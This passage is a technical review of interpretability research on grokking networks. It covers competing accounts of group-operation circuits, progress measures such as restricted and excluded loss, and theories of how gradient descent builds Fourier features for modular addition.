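A similar dispute arose over a more general task. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, subject to a few conditions such as every element having an inverse. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition, and the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another, called S₅.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to every element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each candidate c, it then multiplies by the matrix of c's inverse and adds up the diagonal of the result. This total is largest when c is the correct answer. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations and the total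 is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so Fourier multiplication is a special case.

Their evidence was similar to that of Nanda and colleagues. In a network trained on S₅, the totals for two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Using only this approximation lowered the test loss by 70 per cent, and removing everything else made no difference.

Stander and colleagues repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the neurons sort permutations into cosets, which are equal-sized sets of related permutations. One coset contains the 24 permutations that send the first object to the fifth position. A neuron adds two numbers, one that depends on the left-hand permutation and one that depends on the right-hand permutation, and they cancel exactly when the combined permutation is in the coset. When enough neurons test different cosets, only one answer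 remains possible.

Except in a simple case where the matrices are single numbers, they found no sign that the network stores or multiplies matrices. They also proved that counting shared cosets produces logits that correlate with Chughtai and colleagues' totals. So the earlier fit to the logits was real but couldn't distinguish between the two mechanisms.

To distinguish the accounts, Stander and colleagues looked for an intervention whose effect only one of them predicts. If all that matters is whether the two numbers cancel, a neuron that responds equally to positive and negative totals should work better than one that ignores negative totals. Replacing every neuron's response with an absolute value reduced the average loss across 128 networks from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement the matrix account does not predict. Reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to zero,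 but reversing both changed nothing.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, partly reconciled the two. They found that the representation matrices do describe the weights, but that these matrices only rearrange a small fixed set of vectors. A neuron's response to a permutation depends on where one of these vectors ends up, which produces the coset pattern.

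Wu and colleagues also applied a stricter test, turning their explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network faster than trying every input. For S₅, the program ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55 per cent of networks, either the new explanation is incomplete or the proof method is too loose to confirm it.

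### A proposed common algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock, pizza and coset circuits all follow one general scheme. This scheme resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset. For example, among the numbers from 0 to 14, only 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, only 4, 9 and 14 leave remainder 4 when divided by 5, and only 14 is in both sets.

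A prime such as 113 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues replace exact cosets with approximate ones, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle of one frequency. At frequency k = 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, so an approximate coset might contain 0, 8, 16 and 24. Each frequency gives more weight to one such set of candidates, and the right answer is the candidate that belongs to all of these sets.

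McCracken and colleagues proved that, under this scheme, a number of randomly chosen frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to give the right answer a clear lead. For modulus 113, their formula guarantees that four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead of 0.4. The number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in networks trained on moduli of very different sizes. Networks with a single frequency were rare and appeared only at the edge of the range of settings tried.

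Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception to the logarithmic pattern because they learn every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding an embedding or a second layer reduces the number so sharply. They tested only modular addition and rely on Stander and colleagues for permutations, so their extension to all groups is a conjecture. Their scheme deliberately leaves open how the weights carry out each step, which lets it cover both clock and pizza, but a researcher who wants to follow a particular head or neuron through training still needs the more detailed account.

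### What a wrong account does to later measurements

Any measurement of a circuit at earlier checkpoints compares the network with a description of the finished circuit. If that description is wrong, the curve can look reasonable and still mislead. For example, if a researcher used the clock formula to track a network that uses the pizza algorithm, the fit would stop at about 75 per cent even when the circuit was complete, and the researcher might conclude that a quarter of it never formed. The researcher would catch the mistake by first comparing rival formulas on the last checkpoint.

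Errors about the inside of the network are harder to notice. For S₅, the correlation between the logits and Chughtai and colleagues' totals would rise as the network learned, even if Stander and colleagues are right about the mechanism. That rise could be used to date the change in the network's outputs. But a researcher who searched the neurons for matrix products might find none at any checkpoint and wrongly conclude that no circuit had formed.

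A correct account of the final circuit can also leave out parts that mattered earlier. The pizza algorithm has trouble with pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The fixed-attention network of Zhong and colleagues had three extra circles on which those numbers lie close together, but these circles contributed little to the final predictions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that they formed early to correct errors and that weight decay later made them unimportant. If so, measuring only the circles that matter at the end would miss part of how the network solved the task midway through training.

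The date a researcher gives for a circuit's formation can also depend on which part of the network they measure. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse*, the circular pattern in modular addition networks typically becomes visible in the last layer first, and the embeddings settle later.

For the network of Nanda and colleagues, the safest quantities to track are those that apply to both the clock and pizza algorithms. Both algorithms put cos(w(a + b − c)) into the logits at a few frequencies, so restricted loss, which keeps only those frequencies, and excluded loss, which removes them, are informative whichever algorithm the network uses. A claim about when the attention heads began to multiply would depend on which algorithm it uses, and that is still an open question.

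## Measuring the modular addition circuit at earlier checkpoints

Removing the key frequencies from the finished network makes it perform worse than uniform guessing, while removing everything else doesn't hurt its performance. Every checkpoint gives logits for the same 12,769 pairs, so a researcher can repeat both ablations at each checkpoint and plot the results against training time. Nanda and colleagues did this and called the first curve excluded loss and the second restricted loss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers develop most progress measures this way, by first working out the completed mechanism and then applying the measure to earlier checkpoints.

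### Restricted loss and excluded loss

The procedure for one checkpoint is:

1. Run the network on all pairs and store the logits as 113 tables, one for each candidate answer, with a row for each a and a column for each b.
2. Take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each table. This rewrites the table as a constant plus a weighted sum of waves in a, waves in b and products of the two.
3. For restricted loss, keep the constant and the terms that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies, and set everything else to zero. For excluded loss, set only those key-frequency terms to zero.
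4. Invert the transform to get 113 logits for each pair again.
5. Compute the loss from these logits. Average restricted loss over the unseen pairs, so that it can be compared with test loss, and excluded loss over the training pairs.

Step 3 can be interpreted in more than one way. Each frequency has four products of a wave in a and a wave in b, which gives the 20 terms that Nanda and colleagues mention for five frequencies. Keeping all 20 unchanged would also keep cos(w(a − b)) and sin(w(a − b)), which depend on the difference between the numbers. A stricter version keeps only the ten combinations that depend on the sum. This version is also easier to compute, by averaging the logits over the 113 pairs that share each sum, taking an ordinary Fourier transform of the averages, and keeping the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues kept 40 terms when they ablated the finished network, so anyone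 publishing a restricted loss curve should state which terms it includes.

The key frequencies have to come from the last checkpoint of the same run. Nanda and colleagues find them by taking a Fourier transform of the output map and picking the frequencies with non-negligible weight. The networks they trained from four other seeds had three or four key frequencies each, and one used 40, 44 and 53, none of which is a key frequency in the main run. If that network's restricted loss were computed with the main run's frequencies, it would stay high throughout training, as if no circuit had formed.

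Excluded loss uses training pairs because the network can get them right through either memorisation or the general rule. The loss after removing the key frequencies therefore indicates how well the network could still do from memory. On unseen pairs, the loss would be high throughout training because the memorising components give wrong answers there with or without the key frequencies.

This only works if memorisation makes little use of the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues expect memorisation to be spread thinly over all frequencies, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose a perfect lookup table gives the right answer a logit of 12 on the training pairs and leaves every other logit at 0. Training pairs are 30 per cent of all pairs, so averaging over pairs with the same sum leaves 3.6 on the right answer. This is divided equally among 56 frequencies, so the five key ones contribute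 about 0.32. Removing them would raise the training loss only from about 0.0007 to 0.0009. Keeping only them would give a restricted loss of about 4.4, slightly below the 4.73 from guessing evenly. A network that only memorises should therefore have an excluded loss close to its training loss and a restricted loss close to that of guessing evenly.

### Sparsity and the size of the weights

Nanda and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, to track how unevenly a matrix's weight is divided among frequencies. For n numbers sorted from smallest to largest, each number is multiplied by 2i − n − 1, where i is its position. The coefficient is the sum of these products divided by n times the sum of the original numbers. With four numbers, the multipliers are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The numbers 1, 1, 1, 1 give 0, the numbers 0, 0, 2, 2 give 0.5, and the numbers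 0, 0, 0, 4 give 0.75, the highest possible value for four numbers. If five of the 56 frequencies shared all the weight equally, the coefficient would be about 0.91.

To use the Gini coefficient, a researcher needs to know that the network works with frequencies, but doesn't need to know which ones. However, a low value doesn't rule out a working circuit. One-layer networks trained with weight decay on 40 to 90 per cent of the pairs had final coefficients of 0.62 to 0.80 for the embedding and 0.77 to 0.91 for the output map. Networks trained with dropout reached only 0.19 to 0.26 for the embedding and 0.45 to 0.56 for the output map. Yet two of the dropout networks had test losses below 10⁻⁸, and sums of cosines explained 86 and 89 per cent of the variance in their logits.

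The sum of squared weights is an even simpler measure because it requires no knowledge of the task. It shows when the network is moving to a solution with smaller weights, but not what the weights compute.

### The three phases of the main run

Nanda and colleagues divide the main run into three phases, followed by a stable period:

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
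|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | high, described as flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

During memorisation, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is answering the training pairs without the key frequencies. Restricted loss stays high, so those frequencies alone are not yet enough to solve the task. Together, these measures give more direct evidence of memorisation than ordinary loss curves do.

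In the second phase, restricted loss starts to fall, which means that the key frequencies alone give better and better answers. Excluded loss rises, which means that the memorising components are already getting weaker, thousands of epochs before the phase called cleanup. If the network were adding a new circuit while its memory stayed intact, removing the circuit's frequencies would leave the memorised answers in place and excluded loss would stay low. The sum of squared weights also falls smoothly during the second phase. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise, so longer training alone doesn't explain the increase.

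During cleanup, excluded loss levels off because little useful memorisation remains. The sum of squared weights drops sharply and the Gini coefficient climbs as weight decay removes what the circuit doesn't need. Restricted loss is still falling, however, so the circuit continues to improve after epoch 9,400 while this removal takes place.

Excluded loss can end up above 4.73. When Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies from their four other finished networks, the losses ranged from 6.5 to 11, so the remaining logits must have favoured wrong answers. The pizza algorithm would have this effect, because the size of its cosine depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle, while the ablation subtracts the average size. When a and b are on opposite sides, this leaves a negative cosine, which gives the right answer the lowest score. A loss above 4.73 therefore doesn't necessarily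 come from faulty memorisation.

The four other seeds went through the same phases in the same order. Excluded loss also rose fairly smoothly before generalisation in the two-layer network that Nanda and colleagues plotted.

### Why test loss stays high while the circuit grows

On an unseen pair, the full network adds the circuit's logits to misleading ones from the memorising components, whereas restricted loss leaves most of the misleading ones out. Suppose that the memorising components add 10 to one wrong answer, and that the circuit adds a growing amount to the right answer and nothing to the others. The losses on that pair would be:

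| Circuit's contribution | Test loss | Restricted loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 4.73 | wrong |
| 4 | 6.0 | 1.12 | wrong |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.04 | wrong |
| 12 | 0.13 | 0.0007 | right |

When the circuit contributes 8, it would solve the pair almost perfectly on its own, but the network still gives the wrong answer. In this example, test loss falls by about one for each unit the circuit adds, while restricted loss falls by a factor of more than 100 before the prediction changes. Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern in accuracy. During training, the network was more accurate when they kept only the key frequencies, so it contained a general solution before it had removed the memorising components that interfered with it.

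### What 500 checkpoints of the same run show

Fuentes and colleagues measured the circuit at all 500 checkpoints in the public archive of Nanda and colleagues' main run. They did not retrain the network for this, so their results are a second set of measurements on the same run rather than an independent replication.

Their circuit fraction is the share of the variance in the logits that the five key frequencies explain. For each pair, they first subtract the average of its 113 logits, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the prediction. They then centre each candidate answer's logits across all pairs and calculate how much of the remaining variation lies along the ten waves cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The table combines these results with their loss and accuracy measurements:

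| Epoch | Measurement |
|---|---|
| 476 | training loss first falls below 0.001 |
| 500 | circuit fraction is 0.010 |
| 1,420 | test loss reaches its peak after memorisation |
| 2,390 | test loss has completed 5 per cent of its fall |
| 2,400 | circuit fraction is 0.028 |
| 5,400 | circuit fraction reaches about 0.1 |
| 9,400 | test accuracy is 51 per cent |
| 9,830 | test loss has completed 95 per cent of its fall |
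| 11,400 | circuit fraction reaches about 0.9 |
| 40,000 | circuit fraction is 0.969 |

The peak in test loss at epoch 1,420 agrees well with the end of memorisation at about epoch 1,400. Nanda and colleagues describe test loss as flat from then until epoch 9,400, but Fuentes and colleagues find that it fell through most of that period. A logarithmic scale probably explains the difference, because the first part of the fall would look almost flat on it. Completing 95 per cent of the fall reduces the loss by a factor of 20. Even if the peak was only 4.73, the loss then has to fall by a further factor of about a million to reach its final value.

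The claim that the circuit forms "well before" grokking is harder to reconcile with the circuit fraction, which was below 0.03 when test loss began to fall and didn't reach 0.9 until test loss had nearly finished falling. Even the early value of 0.028 is weak evidence of a circuit, because the perfect lookup table described above would score 0.027. Its correct answers on the training pairs contain a little of every frequency. If the table also gave random answers on the unseen pairs with equal confidence, it would score about 0.008, close to the 0.010 measured at epoch 500.

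The fraction is a share, though, so it can't show how complete the circuit is. If a finished circuit and the memorising components each produced half the variance, the fraction would be 0.5, and it would rise towards 1 as memorisation faded, even if the circuit stayed the same. Restricted loss avoids most of this problem by removing the other components before testing the network. Nanda and colleagues also measured the circuit's growth directly by plotting the size of each cosine in the logits, and found that the cosines grew gradually over training.

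The measurements support the narrower claim that the circuit had been growing for thousands of epochs by the time the model answered half of the unseen pairs correctly, but was not complete before test loss began to fall. It makes sense to plot the fraction alongside restricted loss and the size of the cosines, because the fraction could rise either because the circuit grows or because everything else declines.

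### Measures that assume less about the algorithm

To calculate restricted and excluded loss, a researcher must know what the rule looks like in the logits. This is easy for some tasks. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies the same split to a parity task in which the right answers form a checkerboard over a 48 × 48 grid, so the part of the output that follows the rule is a single fixed pattern. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues suggest a version of excluded loss that doesn't require knowing the key frequencies, by calculating it separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. They report that the curves were broadly similar to the originals.

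Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's Fourier fraction assumes only that the answer depends on a + b. They average each hidden neuron's output over all input pairs with the same sum, then calculate the share of the neurons' total variation that remains in these averages. This share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 during the stretch of nearly flat loss in which their networks learned to generalise.

Even an ideal network may score well below 1, which may partly explain why a network that has almost solved the task scores only 0.12. For example, a neuron that squares the sum cos(wa) + cos(wb) produces a wave in a + b, another in a − b, and smaller waves in 2a and 2b. The wave in a + b accounts for only two fifths of the neuron's variation. The output layer can ignore the rest, so a measure taken on the hidden neurons can stay low when one taken on the logits approaches 1. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also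 warn that their fraction can rise just because the other variation shrinks. The circuit fraction of Fuentes and colleagues has the same weakness.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses measures that assume nothing about the task's structure. They track the network's internal representations separately from the readout that turns them into answers. According to the paper, these measures reveal hidden progress on parity, modular addition and group operations, but they are harder to interpret.

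Another option is to use only the weights. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) tests this on a modular addition transformer with the same dimensions as the one Nanda and colleagues used. Its measure is an exponent that describes how quickly large values become rare in a weight matrix's spectrum. The exponent was close to 2 when test accuracy peaked and moved away from 2 when accuracy later collapsed. The exponent could help a researcher notice that a network that has already generalised is getting worse, but it doesn't identify the components that caused the change.

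Information theory offers measures of how neurons work together. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, use O-information, which compares two kinds of dependence. Redundancy means that several variables carry the same information, and synergy means that some information is available only from the variables together. For n variables, the formula is

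Ω = (n − 2)H(all) + the sum over each variable of [H(that variable) − H(all the others)],

where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty measured in bits. Three copies of one random bit give Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1, and a positive value indicates redundancy. Now take two independent random bits and a third that is 1 only when they differ. Any two of them reveal the third, but no single one reveals anything about another. This gives Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1, and a negative value indicates synergy.

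Clauw and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 250 hidden neurons to add modulo 97, using 40 per cent of the pairs and five seeds per setting. Searching every possible group of neurons would be impossible, so they first clustered the neurons into ten groups. They calculated O-information for all 1,013 combinations of two or more groups and recorded the most synergistic and most redundant values.

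With a weight decay of 2, synergy rose rapidly to an early peak, then fell while redundancy and test accuracy rose. Clauw and colleagues interpret the first stage as the emergence of a generalising sub-network and the second as compression, in which the network drops interactions it doesn't need. With a weight decay of 0.1, synergy rose, fell and rose again before the network generalised.

This sequence resembles circuit formation followed by cleanup. However, Clauw and colleagues did not calculate restricted or excluded loss, and their networks have no attention heads, so it isn't clear whether the stages match those in the transformer.

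They also tested whether the synergistic neurons cause generalisation by training them alone, with all other neurons set to zero. With a weight decay of 2, this smaller network generalised in fewer epochs than the full one. But the neurons outside the synergistic group did not perform much worse when trained alone, so the method had not isolated the components responsible. Ablating frequencies in the transformer shows far more clearly what the network needs. On present evidence, information-theoretic measures are easier to apply to an unfamiliar task but identify what has formed much less precisely.

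Synergy may be more useful for predicting grokking than the measures used by Nanda and colleagues. Those measures change smoothly before the transition, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no threshold for predicting when it will happen. Clauw and colleagues found that networks that later generalised had an early peak in synergy, while networks trained with a weight decay of 10 or 50 had lower synergy and never grokked. They caution that this needs testing on more models and with proper statistics.

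## How gradient descent builds the modular addition circuit

Restricted loss and the other measures show the key frequencies growing over thousands of updates, but not why the network learns to use frequencies. Sines and cosines can solve modular addition, yet the training data doesn't include them, and gradient descent only follows the slope of the loss. Most explanations come from studying networks simpler than a transformer, because their equations are short enough to analyse.

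*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how gradient descent builds the circuit. Its main network adds modulo 23 and has 512 hidden neurons and no attention. Each neuron has an input weight θ[j] for every number j and an output weight ξ[c] for every candidate answer c. Given a and b, the neuron adds θ[a] and θ[b] and applies an activation function to the sum. It then multiplies the result by each ξ[c] and adds the product to the logit for c. The experiments mostly use ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero, as in the transformer. Most of the proofs use squaring instead.

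### What each neuron learns

After training, the weights of each neuron closely follow two waves:

θ[j] = α cos(wj + φ) and ξ[j] = β cos(wj + ψ), where w = 2πk/23.

The frequency k is the same in both layers. The magnitudes α and β set the heights of the waves, and the phases φ and ψ shift them sideways. The output phase ψ is twice the input phase φ, up to multiples of 2π.

The doubling follows from squaring. The neuron's total is proportional to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), which equals 2cos(w(a − b)/2)cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ). Squaring doubles the last angle and produces a wave in a + b with phase 2φ. If the output weights also have phase 2φ, the neuron's contribution to the logit for c is proportional to

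cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is the cosine from Fourier multiplication, and it doesn't depend on the neuron's phase. If the output phase were off by 180 degrees, this term would change sign and the neuron would lower the correct answer's logit.

The other two terms are errors, and they depend on the neuron's phase, so neurons with different phases can cancel them. If four neurons have the same frequency and magnitudes, and input phases of 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, their 2φ errors are shifted by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and their 4φ errors by 0, 180, 0 and 180. Each set of errors adds up to zero, while the four useful terms reinforce one another. In the trained network, the phases at each frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle. He et al. also tested predictors with 128 neurons of this form.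 When they confined the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from giving all 23 answers equal probability.

Spreading the phases doesn't remove the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2). He et al. prove that when all 11 frequencies contribute equally, this factor creates smaller peaks at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, their formula gives the right answer, 8, a score of 10.5, while 6 and 10 score 4.75 and all other answers score −1, before multiplying by a common scale. Because the right answer scores highest, increasing the network's weights can bring that answer's probability as close to 1 as desired.

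The factor also connects this network to the pizza algorithm. If squaring is replaced with an absolute value, the factor becomes |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, as in the pizza formula. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel when the phases are evenly spread. He and colleagues tested this by changing the activation function of a trained ReLU network. The network still answered every pair correctly with |x| or x², but its accuracy fell to chance, about 4 per cent, with x or x³.

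### The race between frequencies

Before training, each neuron's weights are a random mixture of all frequencies. He and colleagues follow the magnitudes and phases of each one separately. While the weights are small, the network assigns nearly equal probability to every answer, and the neurons hardly affect one another's gradients. For squared activation and training on the full table, the equations at each frequency are approximately

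- dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D
- dβ/dt = pα² cos D
- dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D,

where p is the modulus and D = 2φ − ψ measures how far the phases are from the doubled-phase relation. The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for the two phases give a plus.

A larger wave in the output weights makes the wave in the input weights grow faster, and vice versa, but only if the two waves have the same frequency. A phase mismatch of 60 degrees halves both growth rates. Above 90 degrees, both magnitudes shrink until the mismatch drops below that angle. Under the last equation, the phases turn towards D = 0.

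This feedback can turn a small advantage into a large one. The equation dx/dt = x² is an illustration, not the paper's equation, but its growth also accelerates with size. Starting from 0.10 and 0.09, it gives:

| Time | From 0.10 | From 0.09 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 9.9 | 10.00 | 0.83 | 12.1 |

Under ordinary exponential growth, dx/dt = x, the ratio would stay at 1.1 forever.

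In simulations by He and colleagues, the frequency that came to dominate a neuron typically started with a relatively large magnitude and a small phase mismatch. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random initial weights determine which frequency dominates. Their proof covers only the case where all frequencies start with the same magnitude, and shows that the one with the smallest mismatch then dominates with high probability. The evidence that a larger starting magnitude helps is experimental.

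The phases align while the weights are still small. If the input and output waves start at the same height, the equations imply that sin D falls to a fourteenth of its initial value by the time β has doubled. A mismatch of 60 degrees would by then have shrunk to about 3.5 degrees. Restricted loss would hardly change during the alignment, because the logits are still close to zero. A researcher would have to measure the phases of individual neurons to see it.

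### Three stages of grokking

To produce grokking, He and colleagues trained on 75 per cent of the pairs with a weight decay of 2. They divide the run into three stages.

The network memorises during the first phase, which lasts about 2,200 steps. By step 1,000 it has learned the training pairs whose mirror image is also in the training set, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Its accuracy on the remaining training pairs has dropped to zero by then, and it learns those later. Test accuracy reaches about 70 per cent, but only because the network adds the input weights of the two numbers, so 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 give the same output. It fails on every test pair whose mirror image wasn't in the training set. With a random 75 per cent split, getting only the mirrored pairs right would give a test accuracy of about 72 per cent. Many neurons already have a dominant frequency at this point, mixed with noise at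 other frequencies.

From then until about step 10,000, the loss gradient keeps increasing the weights while weight decay removes the weaker frequencies from each neuron, and test loss falls sharply. In the last stage, training loss is close to zero, so weight decay dominates, the weights shrink, and the remaining test errors slowly disappear.

These stages don't match the three phases that Nanda and colleagues measured in their transformer. Their transformer's weights were already shrinking before test loss dropped suddenly, whereas the weights in He and colleagues' network were still growing during the drop. The two runs differ in architecture, weight decay and the share of data used for training, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

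The proofs don't explain the delay either. They mainly cover early training on the complete table, where there are no unseen pairs. They also assume very small initial weights, and the main theorems assume that each neuron starts with a single frequency. Squared activation also works poorly in practice, because a few neurons with well-aligned phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. With ReLU, each neuron keeps its main frequency but gains small components at multiples of it.

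### Deriving the frequencies from the data

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, point out that He and colleagues split the weights into Fourier waves from the start, and so assume that these waves matter for modular addition. Wang and colleagues instead begin with the training data and work out which of its statistics appear in the largest terms of the gradient. They call these statistics probability signatures.

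In modular addition, every answer is equally likely if only the first number, a, is known, so the simplest statistics give the network nothing to learn from. The useful statistic is the joint probability of the second number, b, and the answer, given a. If a is 3, every b goes with the answer b + 3, so the table of these probabilities describes a shift by three places. In general, the table for each a describes a shift by a places.

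If a wave completes a whole number of cycles in P steps, where P is the modulus, shifting it changes only its phase. Fourier waves are the only patterns with this property for every shift, because such a pattern must advance by the same angle from each number to the next and return to its starting value after P steps. Rewriting the leading gradient terms as combinations of these waves gives a separate set of equations for each frequency. This derivation doesn't assume in advance that frequencies would be useful.

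The network of Wang and colleagues has separate input weights for a and b. At each frequency, how fast either set of input weights grows depends on the product of the other set and the output weights, while the output weights grow with the product of the two sets of input weights. As a frequency becomes dominant, its two input phases add up to its output phase. If both inputs use the same weights, the output phase is therefore twice the input phase.

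Weight decay adds a threshold that a value must exceed to grow. In the illustration above, a decay of 0.095 changes the equation to dx/dt = x² − 0.095x. The value that starts at 0.10 still grows, but the one that starts at 0.09 now shrinks towards zero. Wang and colleagues derive a similar condition for a neuron, which develops a dominant frequency only if that frequency would grow quickly enough without decay.

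They tested the role of decay by training on 80 per cent of the pairs and giving a tenth of the training examples random labels. The results were:

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | learned | 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | almost all learned | almost all learned | almost all correct |
| 0.0005 | learned | forgotten | generalises well |
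| 0.001 | does not converge | does not converge | does not converge |

With weight decay, most neurons shrank towards zero. A few grew and concentrated on one frequency, and the correctly labelled examples drove most of that growth. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to XOR and report that the trained network showed the frequency they had predicted.

The derivation still relies on small weights and a network without attention. It is also less exact when much of the addition table is missing from the training data. Wang and colleagues give an upper bound on the variance of the sampling error. With clean labels, this bound is about nine times larger for training on 30 per cent of the pairs, as Nanda and colleagues did, than for training on 80 per cent.

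### Competition and cooperation in a shared embedding

Competition between frequencies within each separate neuron can't explain why the transformer of Nanda and colleagues ended up with only five key frequencies. If each of its 512 neurons had settled on one of the 56 frequencies at random, the chance of every frequency appearing at least once would be over 99 per cent. The network of He and colleagues does use all 11 frequencies available modulo 23. But in the transformer, all neurons depend on the same embedding, so a frequency that disappears from the embedding becomes unavailable to every neuron.

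In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of competition in a network with a trainable embedding and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, but no attention. Three to five frequencies usually survived. They trained the network repeatedly from the same ten initial embeddings, varying the other initial weights and the data. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength in the embedding and how often it survived was 0.85.

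To test for causation, they changed the strength of one frequency before training. It almost always survived when they made it much stronger than average, and rarely did when they made it much weaker. Initial growth also mattered. A linear classifier using a frequency's strength and its rate of change early in training predicted survival with 84 per cent accuracy.

A simple race between frequencies doesn't explain all of Ding and colleagues' results. In one experiment, they made two frequencies strong and reduced the rest almost to zero. The strongest always survived, but sometimes one of the very weak frequencies recovered and the second strongest died out. They don't explain why.

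Frequencies also complement each other, because each one separates the right answer from different wrong ones. When Ding and colleagues kept only one frequency in a trained network, it couldn't solve the task. With two, the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. They could describe the changes in the frequencies' strengths with a linear differential equation, in which some pairs sped up each other's growth and others slowed it. This is compatible with the products in He and colleagues' equations, because the linear equation's coefficients were fitted to finished runs, whereas the products come from the early gradient in a different network.

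### More general theories of feature emergence

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) presents a theory that covers groups in general, including modular addition. In this theory, the output layer first learns to fit the training labels using the random outputs of the hidden neurons. Next, each neuron learns a feature on its own. Finally, the neurons start to affect one another.

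During the independent stage, each neuron's weights climb an energy function:

E is half the sum, over all answers c, of the squared difference between the neuron's total output on training pairs whose answer is c and the average total.

The energy is high when the neuron's output differs systematically between answers. Tian proves that, for squared activation, an odd modulus and the full addition table, every local maximum of the energy has a single frequency. A neuron that follows the energy's gradient uphill therefore ends at one frequency, determined by its starting weights.

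Later interactions promote variety. Neurons with similar outputs push each other apart, and once the network has learned some frequencies, the gradient pushes it towards the missing ones. This could help explain the revived frequencies in Ding and colleagues' experiments, though none of these studies tested this. On its own, this push towards variety would lead the network to learn every frequency, but the transformer kept only five.

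Tian's theory and the experiments of He and colleagues appear to disagree about when features form. In Tian's theory, the network has to memorise before the hidden neurons learn features, while He and colleagues saw dominant frequencies emerge during memorisation. The size of the initial output weights could explain the difference. In Tian's equations, the hidden neurons get a useful gradient from the start if these weights are small. If they are large, the gradient is mostly noise until the output layer has fitted the training data, and the gradient that remains is then proportional to weight decay. When Tian trained networks on 40 per cent of the pairs modulo 71, they grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not with zero.

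The theory also predicts that, for modulus M, a number of training pairs proportional to M log M is enough to preserve the single-frequency maxima, so the required share of the addition table falls roughly as (log M)/M. Two-layer networks with 2,048 neurons followed this pattern closely.

The runs of Nanda and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula in a transformer. With a weight decay of 1, the threshold for generalisation was between 20 and 30 per cent for addition modulo 113, so the formula predicts 7 to 11 per cent modulo 401. The actual threshold was between 10 and 20 per cent, which barely overlaps with the prediction.

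*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin et al., 2025) proposes another theory for two-layer networks. As He and colleagues summarise it, Fourier features emerge from a trade-off between dormant neurons, which maximise a utility function, and active neurons, which minimise a cost function. Like Tian's theory, this separates finding a feature from adjusting existing ones.

### What changes with attention

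A transformer also has to learn where to attend, which the theories above leave out. Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, took a small step towards including this by studying a transformer whose attention is constant, so it adds the two embeddings. Each embedding has only two dimensions, so a researcher can plot the numbers as points. In trained networks, the points formed grids or circles, with circles in at most 18 of 100 runs at any one weight decay.

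Muşat explains both shapes with two forces, clustering and alignment. Clustering makes sums with the same answer attract each other and sums with different answers repel each other. Alignment pulls sums with the same answer towards the same direction from the centre. In a simulation using only these forces, 17 particles formed similar grids and circles, and stronger alignment produced circles more often. The simulation is two-dimensional, which leaves room for only one full circle, so it can't show several frequencies competing.

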